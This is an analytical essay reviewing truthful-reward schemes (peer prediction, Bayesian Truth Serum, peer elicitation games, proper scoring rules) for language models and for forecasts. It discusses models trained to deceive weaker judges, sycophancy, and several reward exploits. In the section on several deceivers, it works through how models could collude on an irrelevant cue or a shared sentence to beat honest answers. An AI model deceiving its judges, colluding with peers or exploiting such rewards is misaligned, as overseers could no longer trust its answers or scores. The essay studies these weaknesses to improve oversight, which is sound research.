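Confidence rewards need a grader with access to the right answer. For a long proof or a scientific review, developers may have no such grader, and a strong model can learn to mislead a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that language models acting as judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scoring is attractive in these cases because it needs no answer key.

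### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues give the same question to several models, called participants. Each participant takes turns as the "source", whose answer the scheme scores, and as the "target". A separate and often much smaller model, the "expert", estimates the probability of the target's exact answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. The source receives

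ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common answers and any two honest participants agree 80% of the time. The source then scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if its answer matches the target's and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it doesn't. On average, an honest source scores 0.19 and a lying one scores −0.64.

The first theorem assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how their answers are related, and that the experts report the correct probabilities. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher reward. The proof, like Kong and Schoenebeck's, uses the fact that a participant can't make its answer more informative about someone else's by changing it according to a fixed rule.

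The theorem's further claim, that honest reporting maximizes the experts' reward, is false. If every participant always writes "yes", an expert can predict each answer perfectly and get the highest possible log score. The proof covers only the participants. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because they did not reward the experts.

The main algorithm has an error that is more serious for anyone who copies it. As printed, it also makes each participant its own target, although the proof and a second version of the algorithm exclude this. An answer predicts itself perfectly, so the extra term gives rare answers a higher score. Suppose 10% of answers are "no", and one "no" raises the chance of another to 30%. In a group of four, a participant that believes "yes" would lose about 0.45 in total on the other three targets by writing "no", but gain 2.20 from the extra term.

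Qiu and colleagues consider shared beliefs unrealistic, so their second theorem lets beliefs differ. Honesty is then approximately optimal, with a possible gain from lying of at most ε, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16K / ε) × ln(K / ε + A / δ).

Here A is the number of possible answers, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and K limits how strongly answers can be related and how far beliefs can differ. With K = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires over 1.5 million of each, even with the same K. Smaller groups might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that they are. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

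### What the experiments found

In that experiment, the researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

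The researchers also measured how well each method's scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The table gives the correlations for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
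| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better with small experts, and with the largest one it favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the source's answer. This explanation is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorems, which assume experts with accurate probabilities. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so in practice a developer still needs some questions of that kind.

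The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### When several models deceive

Both theorems consider only the case where one participant deceives while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues state this limit and report first results on groups of four in which they instructed one, two or three participants to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed.

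These deceivers shared a prompt but couldn't coordinate on the same lie. Participants who did coordinate could score higher. They could all base their answers on an irrelevant cue, as the graders did with essay length, for example by answering "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters. An expert that hasn't detected the rule still assigns each answer equal probability beforehand, but it has learned from past examples that the participants always agree. Each participant then scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, compared with 0.19 for honesty. The theorem doesn't cover such strategies.

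Written answers give models more opportunity to collude. Suppose two models add the same 20-word sentence, and seeing it in one answer raises the expert's probability for each of its words in the other answer from 10% to 90%. The sentence then adds 20 × ln 9, or about 44, to the score, which would far exceed the reward for an informative answer. Copies of one model might produce such overlaps without any agreement, because they tend to write the same way.

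*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proves guarantees for an earlier scheme that scores written reviews, but these guarantees weaken as the language model's predictions become less accurate. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) instead ask a model whether two texts describe the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs the model classifies correctly plus the share of mismatched pairs it classifies correctly, minus one.

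The paper tests the scheme with an attack that makes texts artificially uniform. Under this attack, the scheme still ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair with a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for direct judging. But the proof excludes shared randomness, and according to the paper, the scheme can fail if respondents add "shared but unhelpful overlap". The argument that honesty is strictly best also requires a strictly convex measure of information. The measure the paper recommends is not strictly convex, so dishonest reports may tie with honest ones.

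### A truth serum for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce it without telling the model the right answers. They gave one model true-or-false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each question. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". They scored the responses with the truth serum, using the 64 responses as the population, and training reinforced those that scored above average.

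Mytsyk and colleagues use Prelec's formula for an infinite population instead of the small-group version, although 64 responses only approximate an infinite population. If a model answers "true" half the time, the share of "true" answers in a group of 64 typically differs from 50% by about 6 percentage points. The group size needed for a guarantee depends on the unknown prior, so they claim no guarantee for sycophancy with 64 responses.

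The proofs for peer-scoring schemes need up to three assumptions. The first is that the responses are independent signals from respondents with a common prior, and that every answer has at least some minimum probability. The second is that each signal changes what a respondent should believe about the others. The third is that whether a response follows the user is random and doesn't depend on the response's signal.

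| Result | Assumptions | Proved for 64 responses? |
|---|---|---|
| The honest prediction is best if the others are honest | First | Yes |
| A sycophantic answer earns less than an honest one if the others are honest | First and second | No, only as the group grows without limit |
| The same result when some of the others are sycophantic | All three | No, only as the group grows without limit |
| No shared answering rule beats honesty on the information score | First and second | No, only as the group grows without limit |
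| A unanimous group that predicts its own unanimity earns nothing | None | Yes |

The third result also requires predictions that take the sycophantic responses into account. Suppose 48 of the 64 responses wrongly say "false", but every prediction is that 90% will say "true". The information score is ln(0.75/0.10) = 2.01 for "false" and ln(0.25/0.90) = −1.28 for "true", so training at first rewards the wrong answer. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise until the predictions adjusted, and saw this in four of five runs. The adjustment is harder to interpret because the prompt is about people on Earth, while the score is calculated from the 64 responses.

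A prediction of 0% would make the formula infinite, so the researchers replace zero with 10⁻¹², a choice that affects the rewards. If one response's prediction for "false" is 0% instead of 1%, the information score of every "false" response rises by 0.36. The first assumption rules out predictions of 0%, but the model can still make them.

After training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed its answers on 4% of 100 test questions when the user stated an opinion, down from 23%. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion present and fell from 97% to 95% without it. The same training slightly increased the share of changed answers for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, by amounts that could be due to chance. The share fell by 9 percentage points for a Phi-3 model, but the researchers used the correct answers to choose which version of that model to report.

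Comparing the rewards also makes it hard to credit the theorem for the improvement. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has an exact guarantee for every group of at least three, yet the share of changed answers rose by 11 points under it. The share fell by 15 points under the Peer Truth Serum, which has a weaker guarantee. It also fell by 14 points when the researchers rewarded only the predictions, which creates almost no direct incentive to change an answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving rarer answers a higher reward is what matters, but they ran each experiment once and can't rule out differences in noise.

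### Independent of one another, or of the truth?

Samples from one model can be independent in the sense the truth serum needs, because its weights and the prompt fix the probability of each answer and the computer draws each response separately. Copies of the model also start with the same information, which makes a common prior more plausible than it is for strangers, although nobody has shown that the model uses that prior for each response.

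A different assumption is independence given the truth, which means that once the truth is fixed, one model's judgment gives no information about another's. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption because the models run separately. Running them separately stops them from seeing each other's judgments, but it doesn't remove misconceptions they learned from similar data.

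AI models often share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were all wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions.

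Chen and colleagues' claim that honesty is a dominant strategy is compatible with models sharing errors. Their proof requires each report to depend only on the model's own judgment, and a model that honestly reports a common misconception meets that condition. But the answer most models honestly report may then be wrong.

The paper's scheme applies Kong's association payment to the models' verdicts on a batch of answers. It calculates the association in each of two parts of the batch and multiplies the two numbers. A model that reverses every verdict changes the sign of both numbers, so it earns the same as an honest one. If all the other models always say "correct", any report earns zero, so always saying "correct" is also an equilibrium. The paper's theorem that training converges to a "unique" equilibrium therefore can't hold for the whole game. It might hold near honest reporting, where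 the paper assumes training starts and stays.

The scheme improved accuracy. Majority votes after the game were right on 70.7% of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Training also weakens the assumption that respondents have separate interests. An equilibrium proof holds the other respondents' strategies fixed, but when all the respondents are copies of one model, each update changes all of them. Mytsyk and colleagues partly address this with their result on shared answering rules, but reversing every answer scores as well as honesty. A dishonest group also loses nothing overall, because the full score always averages zero. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting close enough to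 honesty that training won't lead it to reverse its answers.

### Does higher accuracy mean that a model reports its beliefs?

Higher accuracy is good evidence of honesty only if the model already knew the answers. We can reasonably infer that it did in Qiu and colleagues' training experiment, because the model had been more accurate before they trained it to deceive. Even there, the test measured whether the model's answers were correct, not whether they matched its beliefs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model may have become more accurate by learning from better-informed peers, which would change its answers without making it more honest.

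Mytsyk and colleagues come closer to measuring belief, because they compare a model's answers with and without the user's opinion. But the responses they print suggest another explanation for some of the changes. In one example, a user claimed that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia, and the model was asked whether Ulaanbaatar is. The model reasoned that the user was wrong and then answered "false". It seems to have judged the user's claim instead of the question. The researchers count this as sycophancy, but a model that learned which sentence to judge would improve on their test without becoming less sycophantic.

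## How often do claims of truthfulness fail, and why?

Calculating a failure rate requires a list of published claims and a verdict on each. Several reviews do something similar for one family of schemes, but none started from a sample of claims. Their counts give very different rates depending on the definition of failure.

### One review, several rates

Zobolas and colleagues review seven losses (scores where lower is better) for survival forecasts when some patients leave the study early. The last column of the table corrects for patients their calculation omits.

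| Loss | Earlier claim for such data | Published verdict | Corrected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-CRPS | Proper, without a formal proof | Improper | Improper |
| Uncensored log score | None recorded | Improper | Improper |
| Censored log score | Strictly proper | Improper if some people never have the event or leave | Proper |
| Censored Brier score at one time | Proper if leaving is unrelated to the event and to patients' characteristics | Improper in the same case | Claim correct |
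| Censored Brier score over all times | Same | Same | Claim correct |
| Censored yes-or-no log score over all times | Same | Not analysed | Claim correct |
| Censored absolute error over all times | None recorded | Not analysed | Improper |

The last verdict can be shown with one line of algebra. If leaving the study is unrelated to the event and researchers know the probabilities of staying, the weights restore the ordinary expected absolute error at each time. That error is lowest for a report of 0 or 1, so the best-scoring forecast is that everyone will have the event at exactly the median time.

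The failure rate is 20%, 43% or 100%, depending on what we count and which verdicts we accept. Five of the seven losses came with a claim of truthfulness, and one of those five claims (20%) is false as stated. Three of the seven losses (43%) are improper. According to the published verdicts, all five losses that Zobolas and colleagues analysed (100%) are improper in some setting.

A missing proof is a poor guide to which claims are false. Erika Graf and colleagues correctly claimed that the Brier score over all times is proper for complete data, though they gave neither a definition nor a proof. Anand Avati and colleagues were wrong to claim that the survival-CRPS is proper, also without a formal proof.

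### Easier and stricter tests

In the other reviews, too, the count depends on how strong a claim is tested.

| Schemes | Easier test | Number that fail | Stricter test | Number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 survival losses claimed to be proper | Leaving is unrelated to patients' characteristics | 1 | Leaving depends on those characteristics | 4 |
| 7 calibration measures that existed in 2024 | Approximately truthful if all forecasts come before any outcome | At most 6 | Approximately truthful if outcomes arrive between forecasts | 7 |
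| 26 schemes for answers nobody can check | Honesty is an equilibrium | 4 | Honesty is known to be the best-paid equilibrium | Up to 20 |
| 8 families of confidence reward | Proper if the answer is fixed | 0 | No gain from deliberate errors either | 3, and a fourth at some settings |

Haghtalab and colleagues assessed all seven calibration measures. They note that nobody had systematically studied the truthfulness of such measures before, so their results do not refute seven earlier claims of truthfulness. According to Hartline and colleagues, one of the seven, the smooth calibration error, passes the easier test, but no measure known before their work was exactly truthful even in that setting. Researchers have since designed several measures to be truthful, and including those would lower the failure rate.

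A single theorem can also rule out a whole class of schemes, including ones nobody has proposed. Gokul and colleagues consider measures that are exactly truthful for sequential forecasts, whatever the true probabilities are. They prove that under any such measure, when the events are fair coin flips, always forecasting 0.4 has an expected error at most 1.5 times that of always forecasting 0.5. If the error of the honest forecast vanishes over a long record, the error of the false one must vanish too, so the measure can't detect the false forecast. The theorem therefore rules out any useful measure that is exactly truthful.

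The 26 schemes come from the tables in Lehmann's review. Honesty is an equilibrium in 22 of them. According to Lehmann, the honest equilibrium also pays the most in at least six of the 22, so at most 16 have only the weaker property that honesty is an equilibrium. He lists evidence from people for nine schemes, and the evidence for one of these, peer prediction, is negative. The nine include all four schemes without a truthful equilibrium but only five of the 22 with one. This fits his complaint that theorists have pursued stronger guarantees and ended up with schemes that are hard to explain and test.

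Tan and colleagues used the eight confidence rewards in their experiments, and all eight are proper in the ordinary sense. Three fail the stricter test because a model can gain by answering wrong on purpose, and the Brier-based family fails if its penalty is weighted above 1. The researchers included some rewards to see whether models would exploit them, so three in eight is not an estimate of the failure rate among published rewards. In their survey of earlier work, they name two published rewards that are not proper and list seven papers that use proper scores.

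Whether a reward can be exploited also depends on which confidence levels a model can report. Tan and colleagues classify a reward of correctness plus a weighted log score as exploitable at any weight. But at a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the problem arises only for confidence below 1/203, and the models could not state a confidence below 1/202. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy was 20.9% with this reward and 21.0% when the same model was rewarded only for correct answers.

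### Why the counts can't be pooled

Dividing the number of failures by the number of schemes would mix false claims with failures of properties that nobody had claimed. It would also give a single formula the same weight as a family with infinitely many versions.

Selection also inflates the apparent failure rate, because researchers publish counterexamples to popular scores but seldom publish confirmations that a proper score is proper. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and researchers publish 80% of the possible refutations but only 5% of the possible confirmations. The literature will then contain 8 refutations and 4 or 5 confirmations, so the failure rate will appear to be about 64% instead of 10%.

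Selection can also hide failures. Designers who find a flaw in their own scheme may repair or abandon it before publishing, and few people check a reward that appears only in the appendix of an applied paper. The observed failure rate could therefore be too high or too low.

### What goes wrong

The documented failures have six main causes.

| Cause | Example | Is a theorem false? |
|---|---|---|
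| Faulty proof or argument | The survival-CRPS passed for a weighted CRPS although its weights depend on the outcome | Yes, or nobody proved one |
| Unstated or forgotten assumption | Researchers applied the Bayesian Truth Serum to panels of three or four | No |
| Proper rule altered afterwards | FluSight replaced log scores below −10 with −10 | No |
| Honesty shown only as one equilibrium | Hotel guests earn more under peer prediction if they all write "liked" | No |
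| Scores combined or ranked | A prize for the best Brier score rewards exaggeration | No |
| Motives outside the model | Risk-averse forecasters report closer to 0.5 | No |

Only the first cause involves a mathematical error. The other five can affect a scheme whose theorem is correct, so checking proofs would not catch them.

A small change can make a truthful scoring rule untruthful. Suppose an analyst sorts forecasts into bins, squares the total error in each bin, divides by the bin's size, adds up the results and divides by the number of forecasts. Hartline and colleagues show that this rule is truthful if the analyst decides in advance which events share a bin, but not if the reported probabilities determine the bins. For example, suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If honest reports fall in separate bins, the expected error is 0.24. Reporting 0.5 for both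 puts them in one bin and lowers the expected error to 0.12. If the analyst had put the events in separate bins beforehand, the same misreport would have raised it to 0.25.

Researchers sometimes use a scheme even when they expect its assumptions to fail. Lehmann describes a 2012 survey by Leslie John and colleagues that asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. The researchers told one group that the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards truthful answers. The scheme is guaranteed to do so only if everyone else answers honestly, but the same survey asked respondents how many offenders would admit it, so the researchers expected some to lie.

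Choice-matching pays people partly according to how well others who gave the same answer do on a second question, so it assumes that the two answers are related. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022), whose study Lehmann also reviews, used it to ask Warsaw residents what they would pay for solar panels, with a donation to reforestation as the second question. Only 54% of respondents thought the two amounts rise together, and 25% thought one falls as the other rises.

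Some failures can be explained in more than one way. In Lehmann's example, an expert forecasts whether a firm will go bankrupt, and that firm is due to pay the expert at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the expert does best by reporting a zero probability of bankruptcy. We could attribute this to a forgotten assumption that the payment will arrive, or to altering a proper rule by multiplying one of its payments by zero.

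Lehmann notes that most experiments on these schemes pay a fixed bonus to the top scorers, such as the best third, instead of the payments specified in the theorem. This changes the rule and makes payment depend on how participants' scores rank.

### Claims of failure can be wrong too

Three of the five "improper" verdicts by Zobolas and colleagues depend on the omitted patients. Bloggers wrongly called the misclassification rate improper, when it is proper but not strictly proper. Counting every published refutation as correct would therefore overstate the failure rate.

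Lehmann makes a similar mistake about a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues, who used the Bayesian Truth Serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11–25% or by at least 51% got high positive scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26–50% got negative scores. Lehmann argues that a forecast can't be worse than both a lower and a higher one, and concludes that the scheme's assumptions must have failed.

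The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and two opposing answers can both be more common than predicted. Suppose experts are equally likely to be divided or in agreement. If they are divided, 45% expect a small rise, 10% a medium one and 45% a large one. If they agree, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. When a large group is divided and everyone is honest, the information scores for the three answers are 0.25, −0.94 and 0.25. The middle answer scores worst even though all the assumptions hold. The pattern of scores in the energy study therefore doesn't prove that the assumptions failed there, though they may well have.

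### Errors in published proofs

Garg's Lean project found some incorrect proofs but no fatal mistakes in 20 papers, which is some evidence of how often published theorems are false. If more than about 14% of such papers contained a fatal mistake, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in a random sample of 20. But most of the papers were Garg's own, so the result can't be extended to economics or computer science as a whole.

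AI checks can also miss a serious error, as happened when Zobolas and colleagues used language models to help verify the calculation that omits some patients.

### An audit that would give a rate

An auditor could list every paper from chosen journals, conferences and preprint servers over ten years that describes a reward for stated beliefs as proper, truthful or incentive-compatible. The list should include applied papers, which often use a sound theorem where its assumptions don't hold. The auditor would then draw a separate random sample of claims from each of five groups, namely scoring rules, calibration measures, contests and markets, peer-scoring schemes, and AI rewards. If 10% of the claims in one group failed, a sample of 200 would estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

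The unit of count would be one claim, made up of a formula, the beliefs allowed, the motives assumed and the strength of the result. A family of formulas with an adjustable weight would count once, at the weight the paper uses. When several papers repeat a claim, the auditor would count it once in the failure rate for designs and once per paper in the failure rate for uses.

Two people would independently judge each claim, first as stated and then in the setting where the paper uses it. They could call a claim false only if they had a specific profitable misreport, which the second person would recalculate, and true only if they had a proof. They would also record how much the misreport gains, because FluSight's floor and its multibin score are both improper but differ greatly in how much they reward misreporting. If a claim failed for several reasons, they would record them all.

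The coders would need to judge the formula as the program applies it. For example, a "clipped" log score stays proper if the program limits the stated confidence to between 1% and 99% before calculating the score, but not if it only sets a minimum of 1% on the probability given to the actual outcome. If a model can state only whole percentages, the coders should also count rounding its belief up or down to a whole percentage as honest.

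Some claims would remain undecided, especially for schemes with many respondents and many possible strategies. The auditor should report these separately. If 20 of 200 claims were false and 30 were undecided, the failure rate in the sample would lie between 10% and 25%.
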